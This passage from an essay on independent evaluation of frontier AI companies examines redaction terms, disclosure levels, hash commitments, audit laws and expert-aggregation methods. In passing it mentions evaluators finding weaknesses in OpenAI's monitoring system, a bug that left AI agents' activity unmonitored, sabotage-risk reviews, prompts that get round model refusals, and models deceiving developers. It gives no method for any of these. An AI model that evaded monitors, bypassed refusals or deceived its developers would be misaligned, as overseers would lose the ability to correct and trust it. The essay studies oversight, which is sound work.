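METR offered the exit partly because it wanted to stay on good terms with the companies. The same concern influenced smaller decisions. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so a regulator can't easily use the report to decide which of the four needs the most attention.

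The report opens with a redaction statement, in which METR says that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. METR decided what was important, and called this a subjective judgement. It also disclosed that the companies had removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, without any mark in the text. Readers therefore have METR's assurance that the conclusions don't depend on hidden facts, but they have less evidence than METR had for judging how strong those conclusions are.

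METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Leaving silently would protect the same four companies less the second time, because readers would notice if one was missing. That company could still claim it had never joined the second round.

### Approval and redaction at OpenAI

Other work in 2026 gave developers more control over the text. METR (2026) noted at the top of its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, published in June, that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. A reader can't tell whether an evaluator working under such terms would have written something different without them.

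METR and Redwood Research had somewhat more freedom when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except an agreed description of the project's scope and terms, and that the report explained how significant the redactions were. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, says that OpenAI also changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis, though the researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same.

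Changes of tone can matter as much as redactions. If an evaluator expresses its judgement only in words, changing "serious concern" to "some concern" may lead readers to infer a lower probability, even if no facts are removed. A developer would find it harder to lower a stated probability, such as 40%, without anyone noticing.

METR and Redwood accepted tighter terms when they tested OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could remove sensitive information from the broad summary released to the public. CNA reported that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions. The two evaluators expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

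These terms suited a trial of what deep access might look like. The evaluators said they had not intended the pilot to give full public transparency, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*. But readers of the summary are in the same position as Dye's investors, since they can't tell whether OpenAI removed anything.

In October, OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking the right to approve evaluators' full reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions (The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). The terms Apollo Research announced in November are consistent with this. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's promise to publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence behind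 a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

Apollo has less freedom with what OpenAI employees tell it. It can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. This right is useful because readers would not otherwise know that Apollo had asked.

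### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, The Indian Express reported. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications.

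A week later the company announced new terms for METR and a plan for three tiers of evaluator, described in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public |
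| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier, with six staff who have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. CNA reported that it can require narrowly defined redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

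SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after which Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic wants the right to approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models operate and build a working relationship with the company.

There is some sense in this, because a new evaluator is more likely to misunderstand what it sees. But Anthropic will both approve SecureBio's review and decide whether to promote SecureBio, which gives the evaluator a reason to be agreeable. A period for correcting factual errors would deal with misunderstandings without that drawback. Anthropic has at least named SecureBio and the chapter it is reviewing, so people would notice if no review appeared, though they would be less likely to notice if Anthropic had toned one down.

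### A report without most of its evidence

On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on whether AI is speeding up the company's research. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the assessment began well before the company's embedded evaluations and is separate from them. We should therefore not treat it as a test of the October terms.

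Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on what was removed. Anthropic did redact material, and the findings did depend on it. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions included METR's analysis of what might stop progress from speeding up further.

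The published version kept METR's main conclusion and some of the supporting evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The published evidence includes Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, on which progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and so may exaggerate the real improvement.

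METR told readers as much about what was missing as its terms allowed. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's text, mentions a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR also admitted that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for such a serious question.

Mowshowitz thinks METR was hinting that it published only the part of its argument it was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. METR's account only partly supports this. It wrote that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to reconcile it all. Some of that evidence may therefore have pointed towards a smaller speed-up.

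A regulator can still use METR's estimate on its own, but would find it hard to combine with others. If a second evaluator looked at Anthropic's records and also concluded that progress had doubled, the regulator could not tell from the public versions of the reports how much the two evaluators had relied on the same data.

### Four levels of public disclosure

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of public disclosure. In all of them, the evaluator shares its full findings with the developer.

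| Level | What the public learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that an assessment took place | The developer faces no public pressure to fix problems |
| A statement | The developer's name, the purpose and the dates | Readers may mistake taking part for a good result |
| A summary report | The scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations | Readers can't check the evidence |
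| A detailed report | Also the methods, specific findings, supporting evidence and open questions | It takes longer to review and may expose secrets or security weaknesses |

OpenAI's monitoring pilot led to a summary report. METR's November assessment of Anthropic was a detailed report when METR submitted it, but after the redactions, the public version was somewhere between a summary and a detailed report.

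The same bare statement can mean two very different things. If the evaluator and developer agreed from the start never to publish the findings, readers learn nothing from their absence, and in the earlier example the chance of a bad finding stays at 30%. If they had planned a full report and the developer then blocked it, the chance is close to 100%. A statement should therefore include what the parties originally agreed to publish.

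Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. They want evaluators to keep editorial control, and developers to be able to make narrow redactions but not block the findings. Developers would also publish which recommendations they accept and how they plan to carry them out. A fixed timetable also makes a missing report easier to notice.

### What developers fear

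Developers want control over what is published for several reasons, some of them good. The Indian Express reported that companies worry that evaluators working in their offices could take trade secrets to a rival. They have discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. A report could also show attackers security weaknesses that the company hasn't yet fixed.

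Anthropic gave a further reason for its November redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish wrote that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The argument is self-serving, since the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, but it is plausible, because competitors would want to copy any use of AI that doubled the pace of research.

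Assessments also expose developers to legal and reputational risks. Charnock and colleagues mention the bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. They add that while assessments are voluntary, only the developers that agree to them take these risks, which could discourage the more responsible companies. Even so, they conclude that developers will largely have to accept the risks, because an assessment that could never embarrass a developer would give the public no assurance.

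Trade secrets and security weaknesses justify removing particular facts, but not blocking a conclusion such as "we think the risk is 40%". To deal with mistakes, a developer needs a chance to comment and perhaps to publish a reply. Only a developer that fears embarrassment or legal trouble needs a right to withdraw from the evaluation, and letting it withdraw silently protects it most in the cases where the public most needs to know.

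### Announcing the assessment at the start

Charnock and colleagues describe a compromise in which the developer may block publication of the findings, but the public still learns the purpose and dates of the assessment. Announcing these before testing starts is safest, because neither side knows the results yet.

The likely objection is that fewer developers would agree to take part, and the earlier example shows why. Suppose readers judge each developer by the chance that it has, or would have, a bad finding. Under silent exit, a developer that stays out is judged at 35%. One that joins has a 70% chance of publishing a good report and being judged at zero, and a 30% chance of leaving and being judged at 35%. Its average is about 10%, so it gains a good deal by joining. If evaluators announce every assessment, a developer that joins has a 70% chance of being judged at zero and a 30% chance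 of being judged at 100%. Its average is 30%, the same as for staying out, and a cautious company would probably stay out.

If announcements halved the number of assessments from 200 to 100, the public would learn which 30 developers probably had bad findings, whereas silent exit would reveal none. But only 30 developers would learn privately about their own problems, compared with 60 under silent exit. Silent exit could therefore prevent more harm if developers reliably fix what evaluators show them, but announcing is better if they need public pressure to do so. Silent exit is easiest to defend for a first trial of a new method, when the main aim is to find out whether it works.

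An earlier deadline for silent withdrawal would also help. A developer could withdraw silently until the evaluator has its first results, but any later withdrawal would require a public statement. A withdrawal before the first results can't be a response to bad findings, so readers lose little by not hearing of it. To work this way, METR's pilot would only have needed to move its deadline from after the private report to before the first tests.

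### Limiting the grounds for redaction

Redaction rules address concerns about trade secrets more directly. As Charnock and colleagues summarise Amodei's proposal, a developer could remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

The term "commercially sensitive" is too broad, because almost any bad finding is commercially sensitive for a company about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was in November. A narrower wording would be "information that would help a competitor build a more capable model", which would still cover the secrets that McCandlish describes but not an embarrassing incident.

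Narrow grounds for redaction also make each redaction stronger evidence of a bad finding, because fewer reports without one are redacted. Suppose 30% of reports contain a bad finding, and the developers concerned always find an excuse to cut something. If 40% of the other reports are redacted to protect real secrets, a report with redactions has a 52% chance of containing a bad finding. If stricter rules reduce that 40% to 10%, the chance rises to 81%.

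Readers of METR's study of Anthropic's research most needed to know what was speeding up the research, but Anthropic's competitors would want to know that too, and no wording could have informed readers without also informing competitors. The Indian Express quotes a person familiar with earlier evaluations who described the same overlap between trade secrets and evidence of risk. When evidence of risk is also a trade secret, the developer may be right to remove it, and the evaluator can only tell readers that it was removed.

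### Marking what is missing

Suppose a single evaluator runs ten independent tests, each as reliable as those of our five evaluators. Five raise an alarm and five don't, so the probability of danger stays at 50%. The developer then removes four of the alarming results. A reader who sees one alarming and five reassuring results, with no sign that anything is missing, will calculate a probability of 3%. If the report notes that the developer removed four results, a reader who assumes that all four were alarming can get back to 50%.

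If the evaluator is also free to publish its own conclusion, the reader learns the 50% directly, however much evidence the developer removes. That freedom matters most, and METR had it in November. Readers can then see from the marks how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust.

The label "material redactions" is vague, though. An evaluator could be more precise by giving two probabilities, one based on all its evidence and one based only on what it can publish: "We started at 10%. The published evidence raises our estimate to 20%, and all the evidence raises it to 40%." Readers could then work out that the unpublished evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, and a regulator who distrusted the evaluator could use the 20% figure. Sometimes even these numbers may reveal too much. Scripps News reported that Anthropic's redactions restricted how METR could communicate its more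 detailed estimates of the speed-up.

Redaction marks also don't show evidence that was never in the report. METR found nothing to comment on when it looked for redactions in the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. But the section relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used the models, and only summarized the results. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the rest. An evaluator should therefore list the unpublished evidence behind its main conclusions, whether or not the developer redacted it.

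Readers also have to trust whoever decides which redactions are material. One safeguard is for another organisation to compare the full and public versions. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's own report in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report: Claude Opus 4.6*, working from the unredacted text and discussing the redactions as well as the company's argument. Someone independent of both METR and Anthropic could do the same for the 100 pages that METR submitted in the autumn.

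## Dividing findings among the public, developers and governments

Evaluators, like developers, have reasons to cut details from a report. If an evaluator published its questions about making a biological weapon along with the model's best answers, the report could help someone make one. Evaluators therefore have to decide which details the public, developers and governments should each get.

### Details that do harm in print

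The Canadian department ISED advises evaluators on what to hold back. Some test data explains how to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Publishing methods for getting round a model's safeguards would give attackers a step-by-step guide. Once published, even harmless test questions can leak into later models' training data.

ISED thinks that evaluators need to withhold a large share of their questions, since developers can use published ones to generate similar training material. Evaluators can also use the private questions to check whether a model has trained on the published ones. A model that scores 90% on the published half of a test and 60% on an equally hard private half probably has.

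Readers can usually do without these details. Evaluators can instead describe how they wrote and checked the questions, and add a few invented examples.

Even a conclusion can help an attacker. An attacker who reads "There is a 40% chance that this model has crossed the threshold" learns which model to try, though developers already publish ratings such as OpenAI's Critical. Publishing "The model was most useful at step four" is much worse, because it shows attackers where they would get the most help.

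METR warns its staff that confirming they don't have access to something reveals information by exclusion. If staff denied testing four companies' models and declined to comment on a fifth, anyone could guess whose model they had. METR also refers to unreleased models by animal codenames and lets only the researchers working on an evaluation see the model's answers.

### Audiences and levels of disclosure

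ISED suggests that evaluators decide what to share based on the audience. The public should get enough to understand the results but not enough to misuse them. Governments, evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies can see more, under suitable controls. Developers may need detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, so that they can fix the problems.

Evaluators should decide what to share with each audience by considering what it needs and how it could misuse the information, rather than just ranking audiences by trust. A developer needs the exact prompt that defeated its safeguards, but it shouldn't have the private test questions, because it could train its model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues for protecting the secrets of both sides when outsiders evaluate proprietary systems. Keeping the evaluator's questions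 private is hard, because the developer usually runs the model on its own servers and could record them all.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes four levels of disclosure for research that supports safety claims:

| Level | What researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data where the law allows, the testing method, overall results and a summary of the uncertainties |
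| L1: public with redactions | The same material without dangerous prompts, model weights or attack details, plus a logged reason for the cuts |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to vetted outsiders who accept conditions on its use |
| L3: delayed release | The fact that the material exists and the reason for waiting, then the material itself once the risk has fallen |

Navaie compares this to the drug industry, where companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial plans and data on side effects.

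Evaluators should assign a level to each item, because a single level for a whole report would hide harmless items along with dangerous ones. An item can also have different levels at different times. For example, an evaluator might show an attack method to a government now (L2) and publish it after the developer has fixed the weakness (L3).

### One biological report, line by line

Suppose an evaluator has tested whether a new model would help novices with a dangerous biological task. It could divide its full report like this:

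| Item in the full report | What the public reads | Who gets more | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version, access and days of testing | All of it | | L0 |
| Probability that the model is past the threshold: 10% before testing, 40% after | All of it | | L0 |
| Score: 62 of 100 private questions right, against 55 for human experts | All of it | | L0 |
| Funding and ties to the developer | All of it | | L0 |
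| Two of six staff disagree with the rating | Their reasons, without hazardous details | A second reviewer | L1 |
| The 100 questions and answers | How the evaluator wrote and checked them, and one harmless example | A government evaluator, on the evaluator's premises | L2 |
| The laboratory steps where the model helped most | That it helped with some steps that usually stop novices | Government biosecurity staff and a few named people at the developer | L2 |
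| Transcripts of the novices' sessions | How many there were, and the overall results | A government evaluator and a second reviewer | L2 |
| A prompt that gets round the model's refusals | After a deadline, that it exists and how long it took to find | The developer at once, and a government institute | L3 |

The public version still gives a regulator what it needs to combine this report with others.

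A prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards is the hardest finding to time for release. Announcing that it exists may encourage people to look for it. But if the evaluator waits for a fix to announce it, the developer can keep it secret by never fixing the weakness. Software security researchers face the same problem, and many of them set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish whether or not a fix exists. An AI evaluator could set a deadline for announcing the weakness but keep the prompt private for as long as it works.

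An evaluator who alone decides what is too dangerous to print could also use that power to hide weak evidence. Navaie proposes a committee for each restriction, including at least the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. The committee would complete a form covering who could misuse the material, how much harm they might do, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, which level applies, and when to reconsider. A public log would name the members and the kind of material withheld. A second committee, with at least half its members new, would review contested decisions. This looks slow for evaluators who get two weeks with a model, but a committee could approve routine restrictions, such as those on test questions, in advance.

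### Checking the confidential part

A second reviewer can read the full report and sign a statement about it. The LessWrong forum post *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* suggests that one function of third parties may be "laundering private evidence into sharable conclusions".

A reviewer's statement should be specific, because "I have read the report and it is sound" would tell readers little. The evaluator whose published evidence supported a 20% probability of danger, and whose full evidence supported 40%, gave the unpublished part a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. A reviewer who thinks 1.5 is more reasonable can say so without revealing secrets, and readers who agree can use 27% instead of 40%.

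Independent checks seem to be rare in the neighbouring field of AI alignment. In a pilot study of ten papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny and only one person coded it, but even the top of the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is 28%.

Vetted readers can also check the evidence themselves without reading all of it. If an evaluator has misdescribed 20 of its 100 transcripts, a reader who picks ten at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one error. But adding readers raises the risk of a leak. If 20 readers each have an independent 1% chance of leaking the material, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 18%.

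Under timed release, the evaluator promises to publish withheld material on a set date or when some condition is met, so everyone can eventually check its claims. This promise discourages exaggeration in the meantime. Timed release works better for software flaws than for biology, where a dangerous method may stay dangerous for decades.

### Publishing a hash

Someone who reads a confidential report months after it was written needs to know that nobody has changed it. A *cryptographic hash* can prove this. It is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. One common formula, SHA-256, gives 64 characters whether the file contains one word or a thousand pages, and changing a single comma produces a completely different string.

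The evaluator publishes the hash on the day it reaches its judgement and keeps the report private. Anyone who later receives the report can compute its hash, and if it matches the published one, the text is unchanged. To cheat, the evaluator would need two different reports with the same hash. Finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly 11 trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

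A short text is easy to guess from its hash. If the file contained only "40%", anyone could hash every percentage from 0% to 100% and see which one matched. The evaluator should therefore add a long random string to the file before hashing it, and reveal that string with the report.

A single hash is also no use to readers of a redacted version, because redactions change the hash. The evaluator can hash each item separately, with its own random string, and publish the list of hashes, so that readers can check the items they are allowed to see. Navaie includes such lists, called hash manifests, among the safeguards against gaming. They also make random inspections more reliable, because an evaluator that has published a hash for each of its 100 transcripts can't rewrite the ten that an inspector picks without being detected.

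A matching hash doesn't show that the report is true. The evaluator may have been mistaken or dishonest, or may have left out tests with awkward results. It could even publish the hashes of two reports, one calling the model dangerous and the other calling it safe, and later reveal whichever made it look better. A public register that accepted only one hash per evaluator for each model would prevent this and record the date. An evaluator could still withhold a report it regretted, but readers would know that the report existed.

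### What the rules require

Few rules require outside evaluation, and those that do send the results to different people.

| Rule | Outside evaluation | Who gets the results | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluators test models, with some exceptions | The EU's AI Office | Voluntary, for companies that sign |
| California SB 53 | Not required | The public learns how far outside evaluators were involved | In force |
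| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit of compliance | The public and two state offices, with redactions | Signed, with audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | An external auditor or evaluator checks safety controls | A committee of the company's board | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December |

The EU's code asks companies to make sure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, as Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on embedded assessments. The code also calls for "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues complain in their earlier paper on access that it doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice.

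Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

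The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that one chamber of the Illinois General Assembly had passed, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits tying the auditor's pay to the result. Its definitions don't cover "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a business partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic would count. Auditors can see unredacted documents, but the developer may make them work on its premises and restrict their notes.

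The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also describe and justify the redactions, as far as it can without revealing what they protect. The same redacted copy goes to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* states that these offices get the full report, but the engrossed text and Levi and colleagues' account of the law both contradict this. No Illinois official therefore seems able to routinely check the redacted material.

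The audit also covers only whether the developer obeyed the law, including the duty to follow its own safety framework. An auditor could find full compliance without judging how dangerous the model is.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, does not require audits. By default, large developers send the state a quarterly summary of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Illinois will require similar summaries.

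Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them again, and a board committee to receive the reports and make sure that problems get fixed. None of these four layers requires companies to show the reports to a government or the public.

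The accord is not legally binding, though President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* reports that the accord names no agency to supervise compliance and sets no detailed standards for what an auditor must test.

In December the White House published deadlines for AI companies. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the January date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

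OpenAI presented its November agreements with four embedded assessors as keeping its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but points out that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The accord apparently allows a company to give evaluators less access than it had already promised.

### From the safety officer to the government

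*Escalation* means taking a serious finding to someone with more power to act on it. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators first report to a senior employee who is formally accountable for the company's response, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Because that person may be unable to stop a release, or may have reasons to play the finding down, serious or unresolved concerns should then go to the board or another oversight body. If that also fails, the evaluator could send a largely unredacted report to a government body.

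METR's first embedded assessment at Anthropic, in March 2026, apparently had no formal procedure like this. Anthropic still acted quickly on some serious findings. It took less than 24 hours to fix one bug METR identified, which had left some AI agents' activity unmonitored. But if Anthropic had refused to act, METR would have had no agreed next step.

Charnock and colleagues do not specify what should trigger each step. If evaluators report probabilities, they and the developer could agree on thresholds in advance. For example, any finding that put the probability of a severe danger above 10% might go to the developer's board within two days, and to a named government office if the developer had not restricted the model within a week of that. Agreed thresholds would make it harder to dispute later whether a concern was "serious", although an evaluator who wanted to avoid a confrontation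 could report a probability just below the threshold.

Once an assessment ends, the evaluator may not learn whether the developer acted on the findings until the next assessment. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessments partly for this reason. They also acknowledge that developers may be less willing to host voluntary assessments if evaluators can report findings to the government.

Incident-reporting laws don't ensure that governments learn of the dangers evaluators find. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and California gives them 15 days. But the Illinois definition covers actual harm and cases where a model deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception, so an evaluator's finding that a model could help build a biological weapon would not by itself count as an incident. Evaluators usually work under confidentiality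 agreements, so their contracts should state when they may report findings to a government.

### Whether companies act on findings

In 2026, leading AI companies promised to open their operations to outside evaluators. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to ensure that the results are useful. What an evaluator sees inside a company is evidence only if the evaluator would probably have seen something different at a more dangerous company. Even good test results may not carry over to the real world. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure the results show much beyond the specific settings in which evaluators test a model.

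Useful findings can also go unanswered. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 1,120 findings about frontier models and classified 211 as adverse, meaning they might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

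Of these findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company publicly attributed to the finding. The researchers also found that policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

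The 86% may overstate the share of risks that companies ignored, because a company that fixed a problem quietly, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, counts as having made no response. Even if companies quietly fixed half of the 154, 77 of the 179 significant risks, or 43%, would remain. The study also doesn't cover findings that evaluators reported only in confidence. Companies may handle those better, because they deal directly with the evaluator, or worse, because nobody outside is watching.

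The Belfer Center recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes, much as Charnock and colleagues do. The two recommendations are not fully independent, since Stephen Casper co-wrote the Belfer study and both of Charnock's papers.

Evaluators could give each finding a number, so that the public can follow how it is handled without being told what it is, which might be hazardous to publish. A public list might show that finding 7 was severe, that the developer received it on 3 March and reported a fix on 9 March, and that the evaluator confirmed the fix on 20 March. Outsiders could then see how long the developer took and whether anyone had checked its work.

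## Procedures that combine sealed and open rounds

An evaluator who commits to a judgement before seeing other evaluators' judgements can't copy their mistakes, but also can't learn that a colleague has already found a flaw in its test. Several other fields deal with this by having experts judge alone, discuss their findings, and then judge again.

### Delphi

The best-known procedure of this kind is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes it. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously. An organiser sends them a summary of the answers, and they answer again. After the last round, the organiser takes a statistic such as the median as the group's answer. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or talkative member to dominate.

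In 1968 RAND tested the Delphi method on 14 groups of 11 to 30 students, who gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac questions. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made the groups' estimates less accurate, while anonymous feedback usually made them more accurate.

Later research mostly supports this. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments and found that Delphi beat a plain statistical summary of individual answers in 12 studies, did worse in two and tied in two. It beat ordinary group discussion in five studies, did worse in one and tied in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures.

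In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) found smaller differences. They assigned 227 students to 44 groups, 11 for each method, and asked ten factual questions with percentages as answers. Overall, the four methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi was more accurate than face-to-face meetings on two questions and matched them on the other eight. It was also more accurate than combining the students' earlier individual estimates. Nominal groups, whose members estimate alone, talk, and estimate alone again, were little more accurate than a simple average.

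Graefe and Armstrong chose questions on which nobody was likely to have special knowledge. AI evaluators each have test results that the others lack, so they would probably gain more from sharing information than these students did. But they would gain little if the organiser sent back only a median, because they couldn't learn from it which test had a faulty answer key.

### IDEA

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) gives experts more chance to explain their reasoning. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses it for AI. Each expert first studies the background material alone, makes estimates and writes down the reasons. The organisers then collate the estimates and hold a discussion. Afterwards the experts estimate again, but they need not reach a consensus or change their estimates.

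In IDEA, experts also give each estimate in four parts. Suppose the question is how many of 100 novices would complete a dangerous task with a model's help. An expert might give 20 as the lowest plausible number, 60 as the highest, 35 as the best guess, and 70% as the chance that the truth lies between 20 and 60. People asked directly for a 90% range tend to make it too narrow, and letting them state their own confidence is supposed to reduce this. The organiser can then rescale everyone's range to the same confidence level. To get a 90% range for this expert, the organiser multiplies the distance from 35 to each end of the range by 90/70, which gives 16 to 67.

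Victoria Hemming and colleagues published a test of IDEA in 2018. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups, which estimated 14 future quantities on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' pooled estimates almost always proved more accurate than those of individuals, and the second round improved both. Since all the groups used the protocol, the results don't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of thinking again.

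The protocol takes a lot of time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a model of ransomware attacks with ten risk factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert has to provide 50 sets of estimates and reasons. With at least two rounds, the work takes weeks or months.

### Cooke's performance weights

Delphi and IDEA usually count every expert equally. Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on *seed questions*, to which the organiser already knows the answers. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Over 20 questions, the true value should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's range about twice. An expert for whom this happens eight times is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would have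 eight or more misses only about once in 2,400 attempts.

The method weights each expert by multiplying a score for calibration by a score for how informative their ranges are, so experts can't do well just by giving very wide ranges. Anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff gets no weight. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) counts performance weighting among the standard methods in high-stakes fields.

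Colson and Cooke (2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies. Performance weights scored higher in 32 of them when tested on the same seed questions that had set the weights. In a fairer test, which used 80% of the questions to set the weights and the rest for scoring, they scored higher in 26. But the score combines calibration and informativeness. On new questions, performance weights gave much more informative but somewhat less well-calibrated answers, so a regulator worried about false confidence might prefer equal weights.

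An evaluator who predicts test results well may not judge catastrophic danger well. The method therefore seems more useful for identifying evaluators whose ranges are always too narrow than for deciding whether to give METR's judgement 1.3 times the weight of SecureBio's.

### SSHAC and earthquakes at nuclear sites

In the late 1980s, two large studies of earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States reached very different results for the same sites. In one of them, a single expert's model of ground shaking strongly affected the average. The American nuclear regulator, the Department of Energy and an electricity industry institute set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find a better approach. In 1997 the committee concluded that the disagreement came more from how the studies had used their experts than from geology.

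SSHAC has four levels of effort, and the two highest use a series of workshops. Participants first identify the important issues and the available data. Experts who favour particular models then defend them to the people who will make the final assessment. At a later workshop, those assessors present preliminary results for criticism. A separate panel reviews the work throughout.

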